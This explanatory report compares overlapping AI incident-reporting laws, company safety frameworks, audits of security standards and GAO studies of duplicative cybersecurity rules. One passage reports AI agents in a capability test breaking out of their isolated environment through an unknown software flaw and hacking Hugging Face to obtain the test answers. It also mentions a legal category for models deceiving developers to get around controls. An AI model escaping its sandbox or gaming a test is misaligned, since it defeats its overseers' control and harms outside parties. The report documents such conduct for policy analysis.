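On 1 June the developer learns that the thief used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died. It has until 4 June to tell New York and Illinois, and until 16 June to tell California. If it only suspected that its model was involved, New York and Illinois might still require a report, because a reasonable belief is enough. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California's deadline applies only once an incident has definitely taken place.

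All three states also require a warning within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of weights isn't a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the laws don't require the developer to warn anyone in March, even if it has good reason to think the thief is planning an attack. Other laws, such as data breach laws, might apply.

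After an injury, the extra reports are not much of a burden. California and Illinois both require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short statement of what happened. Sending every state the same one-page report within 72 hours would probably meet all the deadlines.

The gap matters more, and three laws leave it as large as one would because all three use the same definition. In the reliability formula for overlapping checks, this is a miss with a common cause. The EU Code covers the theft because it uses a different trigger, which makes it a useful backup for any model subject to the EU's rules.

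Even specialists can miss small differences between similar laws. CSIS's comparison gives the usual reporting deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours. A company that relied on the comparison could report 12 days late.

A real incident in July 2026 may also have fallen into a gap. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment with no internet access. The agents broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the state laws' shared definition. Only California's law was in force at the time.

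Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first two conditions. The third condition was harder to establish, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries. They pointed out that officials often need a report before they can judge whether such conditions apply.

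OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, but a company with more to hide could have used the gap to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do this, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers, including unauthorised access to weights, require no harm.

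The state laws duplicate more work in their routine filings. Illinois requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. New York requires quarterly summaries on the same subject, and California has a confidential channel for them. From January 2027 a large developer must also file a disclosure statement in Illinois that lists its names, addresses and, if privately held, any owner with at least 5%. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has its own section on developer disclosure. Filing the same addresses in two states protects nobody, but filing a risk summary in more than one might help if an official in one state noticed something that the others had missed. Each agency could also assume that another was reading the summary closely.

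### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in the state laws, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over AI. It also describes how the company tests models, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

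Much of this repeats existing practice, as Anthropic acknowledged. The second document adds legal force, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic welcomed the law partly for this reason, arguing that companies would no longer be able to abandon such commitments quietly.

SaferAI scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because it found that policy more comprehensive than the enforceable compliance framework. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy to withdraw its promise to pause unilaterally.

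There is a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate. If every ambitious promise risked a fine, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less, and outsiders would learn less about what it considers good practice. The danger is that a company could make only cautious promises in the document that regulators enforce and save its impressive ones for the voluntary document, which it can rewrite. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the documents clause by clause and looking for commitments that appear only in the voluntary one.

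The legal boundary may also be less clear than the titles suggest. Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition too, so California could argue that Anthropic must follow both. Even then, Anthropic could change its promises. Under the Illinois version of the template, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't need permission.

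One compliance framework might be enough for all three states, since their laws require much the same contents. Using it in the EU as well would be harder, because the EU Code covers large-scale manipulation, which isn't among the risks Anthropic listed when it announced its framework. Anthropic would have to either add that risk to the version that American regulators enforce or write a separate document for Europe.

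## Line-by-line audits and laboratory tests of standards

Comparing the texts of laws and company policies shows what a company has to do, but not whether doing it would make anyone safer. A few research teams have investigated this by reading standards line by line for flaws, or by submitting a deliberately insecure system for certification. Most of this work concerns computer security, but some covers AI.

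In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter and did nothing more. Few organisations do exactly that, but all four compliance experts who worked with the researchers had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, even though NIST insists that standards were never meant to be used this way.

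### 148 concerns in three security standards

The researchers audited three American standards. IRS Publication 1075 tells government agencies how to protect federal tax information. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, was then in version 3.2. NERC CIP 007-6 covers the security of computer systems at companies that run the North American power grid.

Six researchers read the IRS standard, and groups of three or four read the other two. Each researcher first worked alone, logging every requirement that could lead to poor security if followed as written. Each group then kept only the concerns its members accepted unanimously and rated them by probability and severity. The researchers' independent findings agreed fairly well, scoring about 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

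| Standard | Controls | Concerns | High or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 |

Stevens and colleagues judged the NERC standard the strongest of the three and the IRS standard the weakest. The number of concerns in each standard supports this ranking only if one ignores how many controls each standard has. The IRS and NERC standards both have about one concern for every four controls, while PCI DSS has about one for every 18. This comparison is rough, because a control can be a single setting or a whole programme.

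The researchers traced the concerns to four root causes.

| Root cause | Concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process: the standard omits a necessary step | 76 | The IRS standard requires an inventory of devices but no comparison with the devices that ought to be there, so an intruder's computer could end up on the list as a legitimate one |
| Data vulnerability: following the rule can expose data | 45 | After an attack, the IRS standard lets technicians restore a backup without checking whether the attacker had already tampered with it |
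| Ambiguous specification: readers can interpret the rule differently | 24 | The IRS standard calls for a review of access policy after a "significant change", but doesn't define the term or name a reviewer |
| Unenforceable control: nobody can enforce the rule as written | 3 | The IRS standard calls for guards and badge checks, which employees who work from home can't provide |

The inventory flaw is an example of what Bromley and Powell called a gap between means and ends. Staff could update the inventory on schedule and still leave the intruder's computer on the network.

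Some requirements could leave an organisation worse off than having no standard. The IRS standard made passwords expire at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. PCI DSS had assessors make certain extra checks only at companies that used wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company could avoid failing those checks by not using them. The researchers considered this a low risk, but such a rule can discourage the security measures it is meant to encourage.

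Heavy fines can do the same. NERC could fine a power company up to $1 million a day, and it fined companies even for weaknesses they had found and reported themselves. The power-grid expert, who had helped write the NERC standards, thought this discouraged companies from looking for problems beyond the minimum. Most companies were also unwilling to collect their security logs on a separate system, partly because it would be another device they could be fined for.

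### What the experts confirmed

The experts had time to review only 49 of the 148 concerns. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences at an organisation. They called 10 plausible and rejected 3.

The researchers deliberately chose more of the serious concerns, so the finding that about three-quarters were real can't be extended to all 148. Concerns rated high or extremely high made up 25 of the 49 but only 28 of the 148. On the other hand, the experts had some reason to defend these standards, because their jobs depended on them.

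The results varied a good deal between standards. Two officials at New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for the city's agencies, reviewed 20 concerns about the IRS standard and confirmed 17. The PCI expert confirmed 18 of 20. The power-grid expert confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible.

Other rules and practices probably explain part of the difference. CIP 007-6 belongs to a family of NERC standards, and the expert said that controls in the other documents help to protect the same systems. Stevens and colleagues read each standard on its own, so they could not detect this. The New York officials rejected a concern that the IRS standard fails to protect the names of a taxpayer's relatives, because the city encrypts the whole tax record. But the standard didn't require the city to do that, so another agency might not encrypt the whole record.

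The power-grid expert also raised a problem the researchers had missed. Smaller power producers have to follow fewer of the NERC controls, and attackers can use public information to identify their sites. AI laws that exempt smaller developers could create a similar weakness.

### Nobody to tell about a flaw

Anyone can report a software flaw to a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but Stevens and colleagues found no equivalent for flaws in standards. The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team told them the catalogue was for specific software, and two other organisations that maintain such records also said standards were outside their remit. The researchers tried to reach the IRS nine times over three months and received only automatic replies. Several employees at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but the external affairs office told them to stop.

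The card industry responded, but only because a member of the PCI council passed on the findings. PCI DSS had applied only to the part of a company's network that holds card data, so attackers could enter through a less protected part. The working group on version 4 told the researchers that it had already adopted their recommendation to cover the whole network. The power-grid expert promised to raise the findings about the NERC standard in future working groups, but the next revision was years away.

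### The same method applied to AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) used this method on three AI frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, the European Commission's 2020 checklist for trustworthy AI.

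Five researchers found 136 concerns. Under-defined processes were again the most common root cause, accounting for 60 of them. The NIST text, for example, refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map where their data flows but doesn't require it.

The paper's most striking figures are for risks that the frameworks leave "unaddressed": 69.23% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. These sound like the shares of AI security risks that each framework fails to cover, but the formula measures something else:

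unaddressed share = (concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns found) × 100

The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then used a table to turn the two ratings into a risk level. Since the formula includes only the flaws they found, the risks a framework handles well don't affect its score. A framework with a single flaw, a serious one, would score 100%, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would score 50%.

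The percentages also don't match the paper's own counts, and Madhavan and colleagues did not correct this when they revised it in July 2025.

| Framework | Concerns found | Rated high or extremely high | Share according to these counts | Share the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

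The three frameworks are nearly equal by these counts, so the paper's ranking no longer holds. The revised *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* also gives the NIST figure as 56.41% in its discussion, and one of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

Another of its measures, the "root cause vulnerability score", has a deeper problem because its average depends only on the number of root causes. Each root cause's score is its share of the framework's total risk, and the shares add up to 1. The paper's analysis has three root causes for ALTAI and four for each of the other two frameworks, so the averages had to be 1/3 and 1/4 (reported as 0.33 and 0.25), however the risk was divided. The difference therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that ALTAI's weaknesses are more concentrated in poorly defined processes.

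The list of concerns is more useful than the arithmetic. The researchers agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.90), and four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, each of which at least three had to accept. But the list stretches the meaning of "security". For ALTAI, it includes uncertainty about whether a user is dealing with a person or a machine. The paper also uses as an illustration an Amazon recruiting tool that undervalued female applicants, which was a serious failure but not a security breach.

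An obvious objection to judging these texts this way is that nobody wrote them as security standards. Madhavan and colleagues concede that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI had other aims, such as protecting people's rights, but reply that many organisations use them as rough security guides anyway. If so, those organisations are making a mistake, and the audit is a fair warning to them, though not a fair verdict on the toolkit or ALTAI. The objection is weaker for NIST's framework, which lists "secure and resilient" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. But some of its vagueness is hard to avoid, because a framework for every kind of organisation can't set one level of acceptable risk for both a hospital and a film studio.

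Newer documents supply some of the missing detail. In July 2024, two months after the audit ended, NIST published a Generative AI Profile, which Dhiman describes as covering 12 risk areas with more than 200 suggested actions. NIST is also revising the main framework. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, builds on NIST's standards to help organisations choose security controls for threats specific to AI. A British company that uses the ICO toolkit can also consult the separate code of practice on AI cyber security and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

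These additions are a reasonable argument for having more than one framework, since a company that follows only the NIST framework has less help with AI-specific attacks than one that also uses the MITRE document. But somebody still has to check that the company carries out the controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, even though there are now more of them.

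### A deliberately insecure shop

Verification can fail even where a standard is detailed and certification is routine. In September 2013 auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard. Attackers broke in that November and stole data on 40 million payment cards.

The standard may have been too weak, the auditors may have missed a violation, or Target may have let its security lapse after they left. Stevens and colleagues note that many organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. One can't tell from a single breach which explanation is right, or how often certified companies suffer breaches.

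Rahaman, Wang and Yao, in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), tested how easily an insecure business could get certified. They built an online shop called BuggyCart, planted 35 flaws in it, and bought scans from six PCI scanning services for $250 to $2,995 a year each. These services inspect a shop's website remotely and issue a certificate if it passes.

| Where the flaws were | Flaws planted | What the PCI scanners did |
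|---|---|---|
| Network, such as unencrypted logins | 14 | All six certified a shop with major flaws, such as sending sensitive information unencrypted |
| Server, such as unsafe settings or vulnerable software | 7 | Most certified the shop despite serious faults in its settings |
| Web application, such as forms that accept database commands | 8 | No approved scanner found the three best-known kinds of attack |
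| Data storage, such as unencrypted passwords | 6 | A remote scan cannot check these |

The approved scanners missed three attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form. In cross-site scripting, the attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, a customer's browser sends a request that the customer never intended.

At least five of the six services failed to follow the official scanning guidelines. Some issued a certificate even after finding a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to connections from the internet. Merchants pay for their own scans, so a strict service might lose customers to a lenient one, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

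The web application flaws were harder to find. Thorough tests for some of them bombard a site with unusual requests, which could disrupt a live shop. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general-purpose web scanners, unrelated to PCI certification, on the flaws that the PCI scanners had missed. These scanners missed most of them too.

The researchers then used a gentler tool of their own on 1,203 live shopping sites. They found that 94% of the sites had at least one PCI DSS violation, and 86% had one that should have prevented certification. The survey can't distinguish flaws that scanners had missed from those that had appeared since the last quarterly scan. But since the test shop passed so easily, new flaws are unlikely to explain most of the violations.

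Rahaman and colleagues did not test on-site audits, which are generally compulsory only for merchants with more than six million card transactions a year. Most online shops need only the remote scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the certification most shops receive, but weak evidence about the audit a company of Target's size would face.

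### Audits that met the standard and missed its purpose

In the shop experiment, the scanners broke their own guidelines. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined software that forensic laboratories use on DNA evidence and found that an audit can also be inadequate even when it follows its standard.

Samples from crime scenes often contain DNA from several people. The software estimates how much more probable the evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the sample than if somebody else had. Its reliability depends partly on the number of contributors and the amount of DNA. Before using it in real cases, a laboratory therefore has to test it and decide which kinds of sample it can handle. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for this testing. Jin and colleagues treat the testing as an audit.

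Researchers examined five published audit reports and concluded that all five could pass as compliant. But the audits fell short of the standard's aims at every stage, from choosing what to test to reporting the results. Laboratories were meant to use any failures they observed to set limits on the use of the software, but the five audits avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits. Their reports also left out details an outsider would need to verify their claims.

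The standard allowed this because laboratories only have to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. California's SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom in how they describe their risk thresholds.

The missing limits matter in court. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratories had set. A judge can't make that comparison if a laboratory sets no limits. In another federal case, the court treated compliance with standards, including those of ASB 018's publisher, as a reason to admit the evidence. Judges are supposed to provide a second check on laboratories, but a judge who relies on a weak audit repeats its mistakes.

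Five reports are too few to show how common such audits are, and the laboratories may have done more testing than they wrote up. Jin and colleagues also had to infer the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet. None of this affects their point about wording, since a single compliant audit without limits shows that the standard permits one.

### Data centres that train AI

Security standards may also suit AI poorly because they were written for a different kind of system. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used standards with the design of data centres that train frontier models. The standards include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It finds that many of their controls are still essential, but that none of the standards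 was designed for AI training.

Conventional security focuses on traffic entering or leaving a data centre. But during training, enormous volumes of data move between processors inside it, over a network with no points where security tools could inspect the traffic. The systems that manage the processors are another weakness, because an attacker who controls them could affect the whole cluster.

Checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model that let a company resume training after a fault, are a simpler example. Anyone who steals one has a portable copy of the model. Existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering, and they offer no common terms for reporting incidents such as the theft of model weights.

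A company could therefore have an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a favourable SOC 2 report but still protect its checkpoints poorly. The size of this gap depends partly on interpretation, because under the older standards a company could classify checkpoints as critical data and apply ordinary encryption and access rules to them. The analysis also compares documents with a typical design rather than testing real data centres, and it covers only sites with a single owner and user.

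The think tank suggests adapting the existing standards rather than replacing them. Until there is a standard specifically for AI data centres, it suggests starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a supplement that adapts them to a particular setting.

### Would a second framework catch the first one's flaws?

Neither line-by-line audit was designed to show whether standards leave gaps or duplicate work, because both teams read each document in isolation. But Stevens and colleagues found some flaws in all three standards they audited, including weak rules for reviewing users' access and withdrawing it when necessary. An organisation that had to follow all three could carry out three access reviews and still be poorly protected against a dishonest employee.

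Copying can also spread flaws. One section of the IRS standard accounts for 40 of its 81 concerns, and the IRS had copied that section from old versions of NIST's catalogue of security controls, which NIST had since updated twice. A flaw that NIST corrected could survive in the IRS copy, and an agency that consulted both would find two different rules on the same subject. An overlay that refers to the current edition of its parent standard avoids this problem, but it inherits any remaining mistakes.

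A second check can add little even when it has different authors. The general-purpose scanners had no connection to the card industry, yet they missed most of the web application flaws that the PCI scanners had missed. This suggests that b in the reliability formula is high for those flaws. It may be lower for other flaws, since the six PCI scanners differed considerably in what they could detect.

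The more successful backups in these studies worked differently from the original control. New York City had a system that automatically alerted security staff whenever a new device joined the network. This solved the inventory problem in the IRS standard because the system detected devices directly instead of relying on a list. A second standard that only called for another inventory would not have helped.

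A second general security standard would therefore probably leave the same gaps in an AI data centre as the first, while an overlay with specific rules for checkpoints could fill one of them. Researchers could check whether ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU Code of Practice has a requirement that would fix each of the 78 concerns that Madhavan and colleagues found in the NIST AI framework. If neither has one for a given concern, a company that complied with all three would still have the flaw.

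## What organisations under overlapping security rules report

Researchers have to ask organisations how much work it takes to follow several standards at once, because audits and experiments can reveal flaws in a standard but can't measure that work. The best evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO has counted federal cybersecurity rules, compared some of them setting by setting, surveyed state officials and held panels with industry.

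### 117 regulations and 125 reporting duties

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) lists 117 federal regulations, from 37 agencies, that set cybersecurity requirements for private companies. Of these, 80 (68%) require companies to send an agency at least one of three kinds of report. Some require more than one kind, so the 80 regulations contain at least 125 reporting duties.

| Sector | Regulations | Report incidents | Submit plans or other technical information | Submit reviews, audits or assessments |
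|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 22 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Financial services | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Health care | 17 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Information technology | 15 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| All others, including cross-sector rules | 25 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 117 | 48 | 52 | 25 |

These figures show only where duplication is possible. GAO treated regulations as potentially duplicative if they required the same kind of report. It did not calculate how many companies have to follow more than one of them, or how much information the reports have in common.

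The 15 incident-reporting rules in finance, for example, come from eight agencies. No company has to follow them all, because one covers only credit unions and others cover only national banks. A large banking group may still have to report one attack several times, because one agency supervises its bank, another supervises the parent company, and a third protects the parent's shareholders.

In transportation, GAO cites seven sets of rules under which companies submit security plans or similar documents. One covers ports and ships, another covers aircraft, and a third covers a proposed high-speed railway in Texas. Few companies would have to comply with all three.

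CyberScoop's *Most federal cybersecurity reporting rules are duplicative, study finds* is therefore wrong to report that other rules duplicate seven in ten of these regulations. About 70% is the share that require any report. The mistake was easy to make because GAO said that most of the regulations had the same kind of requirement as another. But GAO added in the same sentence that this "might lead to overlap and duplication in certain cases", and CyberScoop quoted only the first part. The true share of duplicates could be much lower, and we can't calculate it from GAO's data.

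The count could also understate the total burden. GAO left out documents that companies hand over only when a regulator requests them, and it did not cover state or foreign rules. It found regulations partly through keyword searches, which could have missed some. But it also counted several power-grid standards from the same family separately, which raises the count. GAO acknowledged that its categories required judgement and that another team might not get exactly the same results.

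### Four agencies' rules for the same state computers

An earlier study is clearer because it compared the actual settings agencies require. State governments receive tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), criminal records from the FBI, health insurance data from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), and personal data from the Social Security Administration (SSA). Each agency has its own security rules for states that use its data. A state with one central computer department may have to apply all four sets to the same equipment.

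GAO chose 616 controls from NIST's main security catalogue for *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020), each of which leaves a value for the agency to set, such as the number of failed log-on attempts that locks an account. GAO said an agency's requirement had "conflicting parameters" if its value differed from at least one other agency's.

By this definition, 49% of CMS's requirements conflicted with another agency's, as did 60% of the IRS's, 61% of the FBI's and 79% of the SSA's. The SSA had the highest percentage but the fewest conflicting requirements (48 of 61), while CMS had the most (139 of 281).

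The percentages don't apply to the agencies' whole rulebooks, because GAO deliberately chose controls whose values could differ. The total of 390 conflicting requirements also counts each disagreement at least twice, once for each agency involved. The number of separate controls in conflict is therefore between 139, the number at CMS alone, and 195, half the total.

Requirements with different values also don't necessarily conflict in the stricter sense that no single setting can meet both. The table shows five of GAO's examples and adds a setting that would satisfy all four agencies, assuming that the periods they set for states to keep records are minimums.

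| Safeguard | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA | One setting that meets all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of system activity | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 | 10 years |
| Assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No frequency given | Every year |
| Train users in security | Every year | Within 6 months of assignment, then every 2 years | Every year | Every year | Within 6 months, then every year |
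| Review access control policy | Every year | No requirement | Every 3 years | No requirement | Every year |
| Lock an account after failed log-ons | 3 within 15 minutes | No more than 5 | No more than 3 within 120 minutes | At least 3 and no more than 5 | 3 within 120 minutes |

The log-on rules come closest to conflicting, because three is the only number of attempts that all four agencies accept. If the IRS lowered its limit to two, a state could not satisfy both the IRS and the SSA with one setting. For the other examples, a state can adopt the strictest requirement, though that might be wasteful.

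GAO also found 86 requirements that only one of the four agencies had. Some of these may cover gaps in another agency's rules. Stevens and colleagues criticised the IRS standard because its device inventory could list an intruder's computer as legitimate. CMS requires a scan for unauthorised hardware at least once a week. A state that keeps tax and health data on the same network therefore has a better chance of finding the intruder than one that follows only the IRS rules.

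The agencies gave several explanations for the differences, many of which can build up through small, sensible decisions. Officials from the IRS, FBI and SSA acknowledged that they hadn't coordinated their current requirements with other agencies. CMS had consulted the IRS and SSA in 2015, but the other agencies later updated their policies. The SSA had exchanged data with states since the late 1970s, before NIST's catalogue existed, and kept some old wording because states already knew it. An FBI advisory board had suggested changes to NIST's wording.

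All four agencies considered their own settings necessary. GAO accepted that agencies could have good reasons to differ, since they protect different data under different laws. But only the FBI and IRS had documented the reasons for their unique requirements. The SSA couldn't produce its documentation, and the CMS records omitted some of its requirements.

### What state security officials reported

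For the same study, GAO surveyed the chief information security officers of the states, the District of Columbia and four territories. Officials from 50 of the 55 governments responded, so the results are unlikely to reflect only those with the strongest complaints. Thirty-eight of the 50 reported moderate to very great variation in the values that agencies set.

GAO asked officials how much the differences had increased the calendar time, staff hours and spending on materials needed to comply. Of the 46 who answered, at least 34 reported a moderate or greater increase in each, and slightly more than half reported a great or very great increase in calendar time and staff hours (GAO, *Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains*, 2024). The problem was widespread, but officials may have differed in what they counted as a "moderate" or "great" increase.

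The four federal agencies also reported spending about $45 million on assessing state agencies' compliance in fiscal years 2016 through 2018. None had a policy for coordinating these assessments with the others, and state officials reported that several federal agencies had requested the same documents.

Some of this may have improved since. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), which shares its main title with the later count, noted that agencies had implemented 11 of the 12 recommendations from the 2020 study. The percentages are therefore good evidence of what happens when agencies write rules separately, but weaker evidence of what states face now.

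### One internal list for several rulebooks

An organisation can reduce duplicated work with a common control set, a single internal list of controls that it uses to meet the requirements of several frameworks. To build one, its staff collect every requirement and group those that concern the same safeguard. For each group, they write one control that meets all the requirements, name someone to carry it out, and record which requirements it meets.

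A state computer department could take most of its settings from the last column of the table. For example, it would train all users once a year instead of running separate courses for each agency. When a rule changed, staff would check the controls linked to it rather than rewrite four manuals.

The strictest setting can be expensive. To satisfy CMS, the state would keep all records of system activity for ten years, even though the FBI requires it to keep those for criminal justice data for only one. The department could save storage by putting the two kinds of data on separate systems, but it would then have to maintain both. Old records may also contain sensitive information that a thief could steal.

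A common control set can't resolve a conflict between rules, such as when one requires keeping logs and another requires deleting them. If two laws define an incident differently, staff can use one form to collect the facts, but they still have to decide separately under each law whether to report it.

Organisations can also reuse evidence. Suppose a manager reviews who has access to a database and saves a record of the date, the accounts and any changes. The organisation can give that record to every auditor whose rules require such a review, as long as it covers the systems, accounts and dates that the auditor asks about.

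Keeping records in perfect order doesn't reduce the number of audits, because four agencies can each inspect the same record and an organisation can't make one agency accept another's conclusions. Participants in GAO's industry panels called mutual acceptance of conclusions "reciprocity" and considered it the area where harmonisation had made the least progress.

Shared evidence also makes the checks less independent. Suppose one auditor misses 20% of problems, and 90% of those misses come from errors in a file that every auditor uses. Under the reliability formula for overlapping checks, seven auditors together would still miss about 18% of problems. An organisation that gives every auditor the same file therefore saves time but gets little extra protection from the later audits, unless some of the auditors also test the system themselves.

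### Seven auditors and half of the staff's time

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) summarises two panels held in May 2025 with 12 representatives of industries such as finance, chemicals and water. A panel of seven met in September 2025, and a panel of six met in July 2026. GAO published the July panel's results on 28 September 2026, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of that panel by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

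One participant in May 2025 said that up to seven auditors could ask an organisation in their sector for the same information. These requests may well duplicate work, but that depends on what the auditors do with the information. Auditors who read the same document and then run different tests might find different faults.

The number of rules varied widely between industries, from one regulation for one participant to 13 for another. Several participants complained that regulators defined terms vaguely or in ways that didn't suit their industry. For example, rules for office computers may not suit the systems that control factory machinery.

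Participants also complained that deadlines for reporting an incident differ. In September 2025, one participant said their sector already had to report to its regulator within one hour. A proposed federal rule, CIRCIA, would require another report within 72 hours. In 2026, financial representatives described three deadlines for a single incident: 72 hours for the regulator of credit unions, 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and four business days for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

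A company can meet deadlines like these by reporting to everyone within the shortest one. The different definitions are a bigger problem, because staff may have to assess the same attack under several rules while still trying to stop it. It is unclear how many institutions would owe all three financial reports, since credit unions belong to their members and rarely sell shares to the public. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), officials have given a lot of attention to fitting the final rule into existing requirements.

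One participant in 2026 described something closer to a real conflict, in which power companies have to protect sensitive information about the grid but some reporting rules require them to send sensitive details of an incident to regulators. GAO did not elaborate. Ampyx Cyber thinks a power-grid standard may sometimes restrict the same details that make a report useful. Whether a company could comply with both the standard and the reporting rules would depend on how it is allowed to share the information.

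Overlapping reports can also be useful. American power companies report some incidents to the Department of Energy and others under a standard from NERC, which sets rules for the grid. The two requirements have different thresholds. According to Ampyx Cyber, the gap between what companies reported to the department and what they reported to NERC was part of the record for a later federal order on reporting. A regulator with only one set of reports could not have made that comparison, and Landau gave the same reason for keeping a second office.

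The consultancy's figures also suggest that filing reports under the NERC standard takes little time. Power companies sent 16 reports in the standard's first four years, and none was about an incident that met the full definition of reportable. Companies can already use the Department of Energy's form to report both to the department and under the NERC standard. Deciding which events to report may take much longer than filling in the form, since staff have to consider many events they never report.

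In May 2025, a few participants said that cybersecurity compliance took more than 50% of their staff's time. A few also said that some organisations spent tens of millions of dollars on it, and that employers often moved security experts from finding threats to compliance work. Small organisations faced many of the same rules with few or no compliance staff. In September 2025, several participants again said that overlapping requirements left them less time to respond to attacks or improve their defences.

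A few participants in 2025 also saw benefits in the rules, saying that before federal rules existed, it had been hard to persuade executives to invest in security at all. One participant said that the NIST Cybersecurity Framework had helped their sector find common ground between different rules. This suggests that a new framework can reduce duplicated work if people use it to organise their existing duties instead of treating it as another set of requirements.

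### Whose time, and doing what?

The 50% figure is a claim by "a few" participants, not a measurement, and GAO used "a few" to mean two to four of the 12. Only two of the 12 represented individual companies, Fiserv and Cummins. The others came from trade associations and similar groups, so some of the claims about staff time may be second-hand.

GAO chose the participants partly at random, but only from organisations that had commented on the proposed reporting rule or on how to harmonise regulations. Companies that find the rules easy to follow are less likely to comment. The September 2025 and July 2026 panels also weren't entirely separate samples, since the Electric Power Supply Association had a representative on both. GAO kept individual comments confidential, which probably made participants more candid but prevents outsiders from checking their claims.

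Regulated companies have an interest in fewer rules and lobby for them. In an opinion piece on the US Chamber of Commerce's website, Frank Cilluffo called for companies to report an incident once and leave agencies to share the information. This may be good advice, but companies would ask for it even if the extra reports were useful to regulators and only inconvenient to write. Agencies have interests too, so their claims that their own rules are necessary deserve the same caution.

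Even an accurate figure for compliance time would include work that protects people. Suppose a company's 20 security staff spend half their time on compliance, the equivalent of ten full-time jobs. Six of those jobs might be access reviews and scans that a careful company would do anyway, and two might meet requirements found in only one framework. Duplication would then account for the remaining two jobs, or 10% of the team's time. To measure duplication, researchers would have to record what staff did and work out which tasks would no longer be needed if one framework were removed.

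The time companies lose to overlapping rules also doesn't prove that they are less secure. The panels didn't compare breaches at companies with many rules and companies with few. Several participants in September 2025 wanted better ways to measure whether regulations work, and one suggested comparing the benefits of reporting within 48 hours and within 72.

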